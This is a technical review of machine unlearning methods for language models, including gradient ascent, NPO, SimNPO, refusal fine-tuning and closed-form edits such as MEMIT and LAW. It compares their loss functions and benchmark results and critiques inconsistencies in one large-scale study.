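Suppose we ask a model where James Gobbo lives. The first word of its reply is "Toorak" with probability 0.6, "Melbourne" with probability 0.3, or "I", the start of "I don't know", with probability 0.1. The model computes these probabilities from a score for each word, called a logit, by exponentiating each score and dividing the result by the sum of all the results. A real training step changes the weights, which changes the scores, but the example below changes the scores directly, with a step size of 1.

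| First word of the reply | "Toorak" | "Melbourne" | "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Gradient ascent or NPO | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Supervised refusal training | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Preference refusal training | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

Gradient ascent minimizes $\log p(\text{Toorak})$. The derivative of this loss is $1-p$ for the answer's score and $-p$ for every other word's, where $p$ is the probability of the word being scored, so the step lowers "Toorak" by 0.4 and raises "Melbourne" by 0.3 and "I" by 0.1. The most likely alternative gains the most, and "Melbourne" ends up just ahead of "Toorak". NPO's first step is identical.

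Supervised refusal training minimizes $-\log p(\text{I})$, which raises the score for "I" by 0.9 and lowers the other two in proportion to their probabilities. Preference refusal training raises "I" by 0.5, lowers "Toorak" by 0.5 and leaves the score for "Melbourne" unchanged. The methods diverge much further over the next few hundred steps.

### Why gradient ascent does not stop

The gradient ascent loss is

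$$\mathcal{L}_{GA} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log p(y \mid x)\right]$$

and it has no lower bound, because $\log p$ goes to minus infinity as $p$ goes to zero. Reducing an answer's probability from 1 to 0.01 lowers the loss by 4.6. Reducing it from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers the loss by another 4.6, although the model had almost certainly stopped giving the answer by then.

Gradient ascent also takes larger steps as the model forgets a fact. In the example, the score for "Toorak" falls by 0.4 when its probability is 0.6, and would fall by 0.99 when its probability is 0.01. In a forget set of thousands of facts, those that disappear first would keep contributing large gradients while the developer trains on the ones that remain.

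Zhang, Lin and colleagues tracked the resulting collapse on TOFU in *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024). When they removed 1% of the data, forget quality (the p-value from the comparison with a retrained model) peaked at the sixth gradient step and then fell drastically. A developer could stop early, but the right time to stop varied from case to case, and the researchers found no pattern.

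*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey by Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), concludes that gradient ascent starts a new trajectory rather than running training in reverse, as people often describe it, and leaves the model's internal representations largely intact. The derivative is consistent with this, because the model learned the fact while its probability was low and the gradients were large, whereas ascent starts where the probability is high and the gradients are small. Nothing makes ascent stop at the probability the answer had before training. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) compares overshooting to the Streisand effect because it can make the forget set more noticeable in the model.

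### Fewer words, or a retain set

Part of the damage comes from words that have nothing to do with the fact. If the answer is "Her father was a baker", gradient ascent also makes "was a" less likely after "Her father". Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Forgetting*, propose SeUL, which applies the ascent loss only to chosen spans:

$$\mathcal{L}_{SeUL} = \sum_{s}\ \sum_{t \in s} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

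where $s$ runs over the spans and $x_{<t}$ is the text before word $t$. They removed 32 passages of 200 tokens each from several models and compared SeUL with ascent on the whole text, using the same forgetting threshold to decide when to stop. On GPT-Neo 125M, perplexity on dialogue rose from 43.6 to 539.1 with the whole text and to 179.8 with SeUL. On Llama-2-7B it rose from 9.0 to 21.0 and 16.3. So SeUL reduced the damage considerably, but even 32 passages still cost a 7-billion-parameter model a good deal of fluency.

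The default rule for choosing spans is weak. It selects words that the original model gave a below-average log-probability, on the assumption that private details are rare. Human annotators marked 3.1% of the text, while the rule marked 13.7% and included only 72% of the spans they had marked. It could also miss an answer that the model has learned well, because the model would give that answer a high probability. A list of triples avoids this problem, since the object of each triple is the span to forget.

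Unlearning only selected spans also protects against a malicious deletion request. In their only example of this, Wang, Zeng and colleagues added "Trump is the 45th president of the United States" to every passage in the forget set. GPT-Neo 1.3B could no longer complete that sentence after gradient ascent on the whole text, but it still could after SeUL.

Gradient difference deals with the damage by adding the retain loss:

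$$\mathcal{L}_{GD} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log p(y \mid x)\right] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[\log p(y \mid x)\right]$$

The forget term still has no lower bound, so neither does the sum. The retain term also reacts late, because its gradient on a retained answer is proportional to $1-p$, which is close to zero while the model answers confidently and grows only once that answer's probability has started to fall. It protects only the facts in the retain set and whatever depends on the same weights.

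The gain can still be large. On the 40 factual questions where gradient ascent scored 0.00 everywhere with Llama-2-7B, Li and colleagues found that gradient difference had a ROUGE score of 0.62 on the retain set and 0.30 on the forget set. But anchoring to the retain set does not always prevent collapse. A variant trained to keep the model's retain-set predictions close to the original model's, as measured by KL divergence (a distance between probability distributions), scored 0.00 on both sets.

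### NPO weakens the push as the answer fades

NPO comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for training models on human choices between two replies. DPO takes a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$ and minimizes

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \operatorname{sigmoid}\left(\beta\log\frac{p(y_w \mid x)}{p_{ref}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{p(y_l \mid x)}{p_{ref}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

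where $p_{ref}$ is the probability under the reference model, which here means the model before unlearning, and $\operatorname{sigmoid}(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. A forget set contains only replies to reject. Zhang and colleagues therefore drop the term for $y_w$ and, after doubling the scale, get

$$\mathcal{L}_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p}{p_{ref}}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

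This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient ascent gradient multiplied by a weight for each fact:

$$w = \frac{2p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta} + p_{ref}^{\beta}}$$

At the first step $p$ equals $p_{ref}$, so $w$ is 1 and NPO makes the same update as gradient ascent. After the step in the example, "Toorak" has fallen from 0.60 to 0.44, and with $\beta = 1$ the next update has a weight of 0.84. If the answer becomes a hundred times less likely than at the start, $p/p_{ref} = 0.01$, and the weight with $\beta = 1$ is $0.02/1.01$, or about 0.02. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio raised to the power $\beta$ is 0.63, and the weight is $1.26/1.63$, or about 0.77.

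| $p/p_{ref}$ | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 0.1 | NPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.0002 |

NPO's behaviour thus varies widely with $\beta$. As $\beta$ goes to zero, the method becomes gradient ascent. At $\beta = 0.1$, a one-word answer has to become about $10^{20}$ times less likely before the weight drops to 0.02. Longer answers reach that point with a smaller drop per word, because $p$ is the product of the probabilities of all their words. If each word of a 20-word answer is still 80% as likely as before, the whole answer is only 1.2% as likely.

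NPO's gradient is weaker than gradient ascent's, so it removes less of the targeted information. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) measured the effect of both gradients on the targeted data and found that gradient ascent had the stronger effect.

### What the proof about NPO covers

Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient ascent moves the model away from its original state in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves it in proportion to the logarithm of that number. In a simplified case with a single answer that is already unlikely, each step lowers the answer's log-probability by the weight $w$. After 1,000 steps, gradient ascent has lowered it by 1,000. NPO has lowered it by about 8 with $\beta = 1$ or about 53 with $\beta = 0.1$, because its steps shrink as the log-probability falls.

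The theorem covers logistic regression with two classes, no more forget examples than input dimensions, and inputs nearly at right angles. The last condition means that unlearning one example hardly affects another. But facts in a language model share weights, and a list of thousands will include many about the same people and places.

The theorem also measures distance by the change in the model's outputs on the forget set, and it includes no retain set, so it doesn't bound the damage to other facts. NPO never stops changing the model on its own, because its loss reaches zero only when the answer's probability does. The distance grows logarithmically, which is slow but has no limit. The evidence that NPO avoids collapse in real models therefore comes from experiments. On TOFU, forget quality under NPO rose and then stayed level for the rest of a ten-epoch run (an epoch is one pass through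 the forget set).

NPO usually runs with a retain loss too, which can improve forgetting as well as protect utility. When Zhang and colleagues raised the retain loss's weight from 0 to 2 while removing 10% of TOFU, both forget quality and utility improved. From 2 to 5, utility kept rising but forget quality fell. They conjecture that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes its content, so the model writes a normal sentence with the wrong names, much as a retrained model would.

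### Objections to NPO, and SimNPO

Fan and colleagues object to NPO's use of a reference model. Every weight starts at about 1, so NPO behaves like gradient ascent in the early epochs, and they found that much of the loss in utility occurred then. Dividing by $p_{ref}$ also means that the weight doesn't show how likely the model still is to produce an answer. If one answer's probability has fallen from 0.9 to 0.09 and another's from 0.2 to 0.02, both get a weight of 0.18 with $\beta = 1$, although the model is still 4.5 times as likely to produce the first.

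NPO also works less well on short answers. With 5% of TOFU as the forget set, its forget quality was 0.58 on the half with the shortest answers and 0.81 on the other half. This matters for a list of triples, where nearly every answer is short.

Their replacement, SimNPO, drops the reference model and divides the log-probability by the answer's length $|y|$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{SimNPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1 + p^{\beta/|y|}\right)\right]$$

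(The full version has a margin parameter, usually zero, which forgets more and preserves less as it rises.) The weight on the gradient becomes

$$w' = \frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2p^{\beta/|y|}}{1 + p^{\beta/|y|}}$$

For one-word answers with $\beta = 1$, the two facts above now get weights of 0.17 and 0.04, with the larger weight on the better-known fact. Fan and colleagues tested the length correction on a small GPT-2 model trained on artificial sequences of 20 and 5 symbols. To forget the short sequences as thoroughly as a retrained model, NPO had to lose more performance on the retained data than SimNPO did.

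It is less clear how much SimNPO would add on a bulk list of triples. If the answers are all one to three tokens long, dividing by length changes little. SimNPO also starts close to gradient ascent on these facts, since a one-word answer with a probability of 0.9 gets a first weight of 0.95. Its remaining advantage would be that the weight depends on how likely the answer still is. Nobody has tested this on tens of thousands of triples.

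*Unlearning That Lasts* found that models trained with SimNPO often drifted far from the original model and lost a lot of utility, even with a retain loss, because without a reference model nothing in SimNPO's forget loss limits the drift. Use of a retain loss also varies between setups. Fan and colleagues run SimNPO with one, whereas *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), which includes SimNPO among its unlearning methods, describes it as having no explicit retain objective.

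Another complaint is that NPO damages facts close to the deleted one, such as a person's profession when the target is their date of birth. *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) tries to prevent this by keeping the NPO loss and adding ordinary training on up to ten neighbouring facts. On Mistral-7B, this raised the score for unrelated facts about the same subject from 0.717 to 0.839. On Llama-3-8B, the same score was 0.938 for plain NPO and 0.698 with the neighbours added, but the two methods did not forget equally. The forgetting score was 1.000 with the neighbours and 0.635 without them. The unmodified Llama model scored 0.728 on the unrelated facts, so plain NPO somehow improved the answers, and the score can't be measuring damage alone.

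### Two kinds of refusal training

Supervised refusal training replaces each old answer with a refusal $\tilde y$ and trains as usual:

$$\mathcal{L}_{refuse} = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log p(\tilde y \mid x)\right]$$

Maini and colleagues use 100 wordings of "I don't know" as targets. Some published wordings are false, such as "That hasn't been included in my training data", which is listed in *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection* (2025). The developer of an unlearned model knows that the data was included.

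Preference refusal training uses the DPO loss, with the refusal as $y_w$ and the old answer as $y_l$, so it directly pushes down the old answer's probability. The names in the literature can be misleading. Maini and colleagues call their supervised version "preference optimization", and Li and colleagues label a refusal baseline "DPO". *OpenUnlearning* calls the supervised version IdkNLL and the preference version IdkDPO.

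The difference matters because supervised training barely lowers the old answer's score once the refusal is very likely. When "I" has a probability of 0.99, "Toorak" and "Melbourne" share the remaining 0.01, and each step lowers their scores by less than 0.01. "Toorak" may still be the model's most likely answer if anything stops it from starting with "I". The scores in *OpenUnlearning* are consistent with this. On a scale where 1 means no trace of the old answers remains, supervised refusal training scored 0.08 and preference refusal training scored 0.56.

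*Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) makes the general objection that a new response template does not remove the knowledge and that a bare "I don't know" confuses users. Li and colleagues defend refusals as the right target because an instruction-tuned model that had never seen the data would normally admit ignorance. For each question, they also have the model write a refusal that mentions the person or thing asked about. This addresses the complaint about confusing users but not the one about knowledge left behind, and they tested it with editing methods, not with refusal fine-tuning.

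*Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes AltPO, which has the model generate five alternative answers to each question and then trains it on them. This avoids teaching the model one stock reply, but it teaches the model to state things that may be false.

### Over-refusal

Zhang and colleagues found that models trained to refuse, by either method, also tended to answer "I don't know" to commonsense questions. Refusal training raises the probability of the same few words after every question in the forget set, whereas gradient ascent lowers the probability of a different answer for each fact. The simplest rule that fits the forget set is to refuse every question, and only the retain set contradicts that rule.

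Fan and colleagues report results that probably show over-refusal. They removed 5% of TOFU (200 questions) from Llama-2-7B-chat, and their refusal method was the supervised one.

| Method | Forget quality | Real authors: ROUGE | World facts: ROUGE | Retain set: ROUGE | Retain set: probability of right answer | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
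| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Refusal | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO lower both probability and ROUGE on the retain set. With refusal training, the right answer keeps a probability of 0.86 while ROUGE drops to 0.55. TOFU takes the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's words, so a single improbable word hardly lowers the score. If the first of 20 words has a probability of 0.1 and the rest are near 1, the mean is still 0.89, but the model will usually begin its reply with something else. The refusal-trained model apparently still had many of the retained answers but refused to give them. That damage may be easier to repair than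 lost knowledge, though these results do not test this.

In the table, NPO kept nearly all of the model's ability on real authors and world facts, but its ROUGE score on the other invented authors was less than half the original and hardly better than gradient difference's. The utility score reflects little of this loss, falling only from 0.62 to 0.57.

Refusal training can be worse than gradient difference at both retaining other knowledge and forgetting the target facts. On the 40 factual questions with Llama-2-7B, Li and colleagues measured a retain-set ROUGE of 0.45 and a forget-set ROUGE of 0.36 for their refusal baseline, compared with 0.62 and 0.30 for gradient difference.

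### SimNPO as the new baseline

The strongest support for SimNPO comes from *OpenUnlearning*. *OpenUnlearning* compared eight methods on TOFU, with 27 tuning trials for each, and ranked SimNPO first by the harmonic mean of forgetting, privacy and utility. The last column below shows the mean recomputed from the published scores without privacy.

| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Published mean | Mean without privacy |
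|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model retrained without the forget set | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| Supervised refusal | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Preference refusal | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

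SimNPO's lead over NPO comes entirely from privacy, which measures how hard it is to tell that the model ever trained on the forget set. An unusually low probability for the old answers is evidence of that training, so too much forgetting lowers the score just as too little does. If privacy is left out of the average, gradient difference moves from last place to first and scores far above the retrained model, so that average rewards excessive forgetting. *OpenUnlearning* warns that other ranking schemes produce very different orders.

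The purpose of the deletion determines which column matters. A developer who must hide that a person's data was ever in the training set needs the privacy score, and SimNPO does best on it among these losses. If the aim is only to stop the model from stating a list of facts, NPO is the better choice, because it forgot more than SimNPO at almost the same utility. For facts learned in pretraining, the developer may be unable to compute the privacy score, because it requires a model retrained without the forget set.

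## What was forgotten and what was damaged on the largest shared forget sets?

TOFU's largest forget set has 400 questions about invented authors. Only one study, in which Wang and colleagues introduced LAW, appears to have compared closed-form and gradient-based deletion on tens of thousands of real facts. On its longest list, MEMIT and LAW kept both models usable but left 14% to 30% of the facts in place. Most of the gradient methods removed nearly all the facts, but the model collapsed in seven of the ten gradient runs on that list.

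### The lists and the methods

To build Wiki-Latest, Wang and colleagues extracted about 16 million triples from a Wikipedia dump and had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn a million of them into sentences, which yielded 332,036 valid facts. For each of Wiki-Latest, zsRE and CounterFact, the methods had to delete the facts that each model knew. Neither model has had instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests and answer questions helpfully.

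| Name in the study | What it does | Training on GPT2-XL | Training on GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | Closed-form edit towards the end-of-text token | none | none |
| LAW | Starts from MEMIT and disturbs the unwanted keys further | none | none |
| FT | Fine-tunes towards the end-of-text token | 5 epochs, rate 1e-6 | 5 epochs, rate 1e-4 |
| FT-UL | Gradient ascent on the whole sentence | 1 epoch, rate 1e-6 | 5 epochs, rate 1e-5 |
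| SeUL | Gradient ascent on the answer only | 3 epochs, rate 1e-6 | 3 epochs, rate 1e-6 |
| WOH | Trains a copy to know the facts better, then trains the model away from the copy | 1 epoch at 1e-6, then 1 at 5e-5 | same |
| ME-FT | Fine-tunes on the end-of-text token alone, with irrelevant sentences mixed in | its published settings | its published settings |

The learning rate sets the size of each training step. On GPT-J, the fine-tuning baselines used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model's original weights and leaves those weights unchanged. A difference between the two models in the FT or SeUL results could therefore come from LoRA as easily as from model size.

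FT is the closest method in the study to refusal fine-tuning. It teaches the model to give the same reply to every question on the list, but that reply is end-of-text instead of "I don't know". MEMIT has the same target for the same prompts but changes the weights differently, which makes the two useful to compare. ME-FT is the only baseline that trains on anything resembling a retain set.

### Results on the Wikipedia facts

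A collapsed model would have a benchmark average of about 0.17.

| Method | GPT2-XL: residual accuracy | GPT2-XL: benchmark average | GPT2-XL: LAMBADA perplexity | GPT-J: residual accuracy | GPT-J: benchmark average | GPT-J: LAMBADA perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 1.000 | 0.511 | 10.6 | 1.000 | 0.656 | 4.1 |
| MEMIT | 0.297 | 0.503 | 11.4 | 0.254 | 0.644 | 4.3 |
| LAW | 0.193 | 0.483 | 13.3 | 0.139 | 0.632 | 4.8 |
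| FT | 0.045 | 0.331 | 250.7 | 0.016 | 0.487 | 13.0 |
| WOH | 0.467 | 0.291 | 254.1 | 0.001 | 0.173 | over 10 billion |
| ME-FT | 0.000 | 0.198 | over 10 billion | 0.000 | 0.172 | over 10 billion |
| FT-UL | 0.000 | 0.168 | over 10 billion | 0.000 | 0.167 | over 10 billion |
| SeUL | 0.000 | 0.165 | over 10 billion | 0.000 | 0.170 | over 10 billion |

MEMIT, a closed-form edit, did very little damage by these measures, lowering GPT2-XL's benchmark average by less than one point and GPT-J's by just over one. But GPT2-XL still retained about 8,000 of the 26,896 facts it was meant to forget, and GPT-J about 10,200 of 40,182. After LAW, they retained about 5,200 and 5,600, respectively. Neither method would be enough for a developer legally required to erase every fact on the list.

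LAW removed about 2,800 more facts from GPT2-XL than MEMIT did, but lost two more points of benchmark average. On GPT-J, it removed about 4,600 more and lost one more point. LAW could be deleting facts more efficiently or just more aggressively. MEMIT also removes more facts and does more damage when the developer lowers $\lambda$, the weight on ordinary keys, but Wang and colleagues report only one MEMIT result for each model and list. To tell which explanation is right, they would need a MEMIT run that leaves 19% of the facts in GPT2-XL.

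The word-overlap score, QA-F1, doesn't favour LAW on GPT-J either, at 0.085 for LAW and 0.075 for MEMIT. By residual accuracy, however, MEMIT left nearly twice as many facts as LAW, so LAW's lead on this model depends on the measure.

Gradient ascent ended in collapse, with or without restricting the loss to the answer. So did ME-FT, despite its irrelevant sentences.

FT removed 98% of the facts from GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Its benchmark average fell to 0.487, slightly below the 0.511 of an unedited GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion. This is serious damage, but the model still scored far above guessing.

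Some of the damage attributed to FT may also come from the model predicting the end of the text too soon. On GPT2-XL, LAMBADA accuracy fell from 0.512 to 0.148, while HellaSwag fell from 0.509 to 0.432 and ARC-Easy from 0.511 to 0.413. LAMBADA tests next-word prediction, so a model that predicts end-of-text instead will fail it. HellaSwag and ARC-Easy are multiple-choice tests that compare supplied answers, so early stopping should affect them much less. LAMBADA perplexity rose 24-fold, as it would if an otherwise intact model put about 96% of its probability on end-of-text. The multiple-choice scores still fell by eight to ten points, so early stopping cannot explain all the damage. Repeating the LAMBADA test with the end-of-text token blocked would show how much of the drop it accounts for.

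### Results on the two shorter lists

Each cell below gives residual accuracy first and benchmark average second.

| Method | GPT2-XL, zsRE | GPT2-XL, CounterFact | GPT-J, zsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 1.000 / 0.511 | 1.000 / 0.511 | 1.000 / 0.656 | 1.000 / 0.656 |
| MEMIT | 0.046 / 0.513 | 0.193 / 0.498 | 0.055 / 0.657 | 0.206 / 0.650 |
| LAW | 0.005 / 0.511 | 0.109 / 0.489 | 0.000 or 0.045 / 0.647 | 0.031 or 0.086 / 0.639 |
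| FT | 0.421 / 0.505 | 0.178 / 0.503 | 0.618 / 0.659 | 0.400 / 0.654 |
| WOH | 0.518 / 0.499 | 0.598 / 0.476 | 0.693 / 0.652 | 0.540 / 0.654 |
| ME-FT | 0.509 / 0.480 | 0.180 / 0.359 | 0.075 / 0.587 | 0.214 / 0.511 |
| FT-UL | 0.000 / 0.240 | 0.000 / 0.176 | 0.000 / 0.170 | 0.000 / 0.171 |
| SeUL | 0.096 / 0.491 | 0.000 / 0.356 | 0.742 / 0.651 | 0.539 / 0.665 |

On 3,680 known facts from CounterFact, ordinary fine-tuning (FT) of GPT2-XL towards the same target did at least as well as MEMIT's closed-form edit. FT left fewer facts intact and had a slightly higher benchmark average, and both its QA-F1 (0.093 compared with 0.144) and its LAMBADA perplexity (10.2 compared with 11.8) were lower. LAW deleted more than either of them but lost about one more point on the benchmark average.

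MEMIT's advantage over FT is clear on zsRE, where both models kept their benchmark scores but FT left 42% of the facts in GPT2-XL and 62% in GPT-J. The most natural explanation is that FT had not trained for long enough. Wang and colleagues note that further training easily brings FT to zero accuracy but raises perplexity above ten billion. They don't report results between these two extremes, where a developer would look for a usable model.

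SeUL's results show the same gap. On zsRE, it removed 90% of GPT2-XL's known facts and lowered the model's benchmark average by two points, a respectable result for gradient ascent without a retain set. On GPT-J, it used the same learning rate and number of epochs for all three lists. These settings were too weak for zsRE and CounterFact, leaving 74% and 54% of the facts in place with little or no sign of damage to the model, but far too strong for Wiki-Latest, where they destroyed it.

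### Damage outside the three benchmarks

Wang and colleagues also measured how well the edited models predict ordinary web text, using 1,000 samples from FineWeb-Edu, an educational collection. The scores are log perplexities, so an increase of 0.1 means perplexity rose by about 10%.

| Model and method | Before | After zsRE | After CounterFact | After Wiki-Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 2.66 | 2.67 | 2.70 | 2.72 |
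| GPT2-XL, LAW | 2.66 | 2.68 | 2.73 | 2.75 |
| GPT2-XL, SeUL | 2.66 | 2.69 | 10.82 | 96.95 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 2.31 | 2.31 | 2.33 | 2.37 |
| GPT-J, LAW | 2.31 | 2.32 | 2.35 | 2.42 |
| GPT-J, SeUL | 2.31 | 2.34 | 2.33 | 121.94 |

After edits to delete the Wiki-Latest facts, perplexity was about 6% higher with MEMIT on both GPT2-XL and GPT-J. With LAW, it was 9% higher on GPT2-XL and 12% higher on GPT-J. These perplexity results are the study's best evidence that closed-form deletion at this scale leaves general language ability mostly intact, because they don't depend on a handful of multiple-choice tests.

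SeUL's score of 10.82 matches what a model would get by giving each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens the same probability. A model can score 97 or 122 only if it assigns almost no probability to the words that actually come next, so it has become confidently wrong about ordinary text. The fluency test does not include FT, the only gradient method whose condition after Wiki-Latest is in doubt.

The tests of unrelated facts are much weaker. Wang and colleagues collected 1,000 other facts from Wikipedia and measured GPT2-XL's QA-F1 on them. The score was 0.085 before any deletion. After zsRE, CounterFact and Wiki-Latest were each deleted, it was 0.091, 0.071 and 0.075 with MEMIT, and 0.085, 0.076 and 0.074 with LAW. They conclude that LAW retains unrelated knowledge about as well as MEMIT.

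The comparison of the two methods seems fair, but the test can hardly show how much either destroyed, because GPT2-XL probably never knew most of these facts. It knew 8% of Wiki-Latest, which Wang and colleagues built in the same way. If it also knew about 80 of the 1,000 control facts, and scored 0.37 on each as it did on the known facts in Wiki-Latest, those facts would add only 0.03 to the average. The rest of the 0.085 would come from wrong answers that share a word with the right one. On these assumptions, a method could erase every control fact the model knew and still score about 0.055. The fall to 0.075 after deleting Wiki-Latest could then mean that the model lost a third of the control facts it knew, or just that it gave more blank replies.

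A second test used prompts that resemble those on the forget list but ask about something else. It has the same problem, with starting scores between 0.015 and 0.067.

| QA-F1 on similar prompts | GPT2-XL, zsRE | GPT2-XL, CounterFact | GPT-J, zsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 0.015 | 0.063 | 0.027 | 0.067 |
| MEMIT | 0.016 | 0.070 | 0.031 | 0.065 |
| LAW | 0.014 | 0.073 | 0.025 | 0.058 |

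Several scores went up after deletion, which suggests that much of the change is noise. The largest relative drop was 14%, for LAW on CounterFact with GPT-J. To fix both tests, Wang and colleagues could have kept only the control facts that the model answered correctly before deletion, as they did for the forget set, and then reported the share it still answered correctly afterwards.

They aim to preserve reasoning, which they define as ability that does not rely on prior domain knowledge. ARC-Easy doesn't fit this definition well because it consists of school science questions, but that makes it useful to a developer who wants to check whether other knowledge survived. On Wiki-Latest, MEMIT took GPT2-XL's ARC-Easy score from 0.511 to 0.518 and LAW took it to 0.498, so neither seems to have removed elementary science along with the Wikipedia facts.

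GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is closer to their definition, but even before deletion GPT2-XL solved only 2.1% of the problems and GPT-J 4.3%, by the more lenient of two scoring rules. After deletion of the Wikipedia facts, GPT-J solved 4.4% with MEMIT and 3.8% with LAW, each with a standard error of about half a point. GPT-J solved too few problems before deletion for these scores to establish that reasoning survived.

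The sample outputs cover only three prompts, so they give a rough idea of what the scores mean in practice. When asked which fictional universe something belongs to (the answer is the DC Universe), GPT2-XL produced end-of-text after MEMIT, "None" after LAW, and blank lines and stray letters after SeUL. When asked about Yago Fernando da Silva's language, the model answered "iban chat" after LAW, so a model with good perplexity can still produce nonsense on a deleted topic. After WOH, it answered "about the Brazilian and Portuguese language". The dataset's expected answer is "in Portuguese", so a strict match would count this fact as deleted even though the reply names Portuguese.

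### Two sets of results for LAW on GPT-J

The published paper gives inconsistent figures for how much LAW deleted from GPT-J. Residual accuracy is 0.0000 on zsRE and 0.0305 on CounterFact in the main table, but 0.0454 and 0.0864 in the appendix. The preprint by Wang and colleagues also has the higher figures in its main table.

| GPT-J | zsRE: facts left | CounterFact: facts left |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 108 (5.5%) | 1,175 (20.6%) |
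| LAW, main table | 0 (0.0%) | 174 (3.1%) |
| LAW, appendix | 89 (4.5%) | 493 (8.6%) |

With the appendix's numbers, LAW's lead over MEMIT shrinks from 5.5 percentage points to one (19 of 1,951 facts) on zsRE, and from about 17.6 points to 12 on CounterFact. LAW's benchmark average was also about one point lower than MEMIT's on both lists, so it had hardly any advantage left on zsRE.

The appendix seems to be the safer source, judging by the benchmark scores. LAW's averages in the main table, 0.6468 and 0.6387, exactly match the averages of the three benchmark scores in the appendix rows where residual accuracy is 0.0454 and 0.0864. The main table seems to combine the forgetting of one run with the retained utility of another. A stronger run may exist, but people outside the project can't tell how it affected the model.

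There are other signs of copying errors. For LAW on GPT-J after Wiki-Latest, the main table repeats the CounterFact benchmark average of 0.6387, but the appendix scores average 0.632. The caption of one main table still describes the utility column as LAMBADA alone, although Wang and colleagues' conference slide confirms that it is an average over several benchmarks. The contrast between MEMIT and the collapsed models is far too large for these discrepancies to affect, but they matter a good deal for the claim that LAW improves on MEMIT, because that claim rests on differences of a few points without repeated runs.

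### Unequal tuning and missing baselines

Wang and colleagues tuned the closed-form methods more closely than the gradient methods, so the study supports a narrower conclusion than "closed-form edits scale and gradient methods don't". They tuned $\lambda$ for MEMIT to the different models and lists, and LAW inherits this tuning because it starts from MEMIT. FT and SeUL used a single learning rate and number of epochs per model for all three lists, and ME-FT ran on Wiki-Latest with its CounterFact settings.

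Training for a fixed number of epochs is a particularly bad choice for gradient ascent, because its loss has no lower bound. In three epochs, SeUL processes 3,636 examples for GPT2-XL's part of zsRE and 80,688 for Wiki-Latest. Wang, Zeng and colleagues, who devised SeUL, used a forgetting threshold to decide when to stop, but the LAW study dropped it. The study's main text also gives one epoch for the unlearning baselines, to preserve the model's abilities as far as possible, but the appendix gives three for SeUL and five for gradient ascent on GPT-J.

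The study's larger gap is its choice of baselines, which leaves out NPO, gradient difference and any method that produces refusals a user would recognize. NPO's loss function and its results on small forget sets suggest that it might well have kept the model usable for longer than plain ascent, but its behaviour on 26,896 facts is unknown.

Wang and colleagues' results also cover only two base models, GPT-2 from 2019 and GPT-J from 2021. The better results depend on settings that did not transfer to Llama-2-7B, the first newer model they tested. When they tried to adapt MEMIT to it, the efficacy score never exceeded 0.75, compared with at least 0.96 on GPT-2 and GPT-J. They suspected the choice of layers, the value of $\lambda$, or a key covariance estimated from text too unlike Llama's training data, and left the problem for future work.

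### Later studies with thousands of items

No one seems to have published a replication. The closest later study in scale is *KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which applied AlphaEdit and ReLearn, a fine-tuning method, to 13 models with between 1 and 123 billion parameters. It used up to 10,000 training examples at a time, but many of these reworded the same facts, so there were fewer distinct facts than examples. Both methods also had to teach the model a new answer, and the score was how often the model picked that answer from four options.

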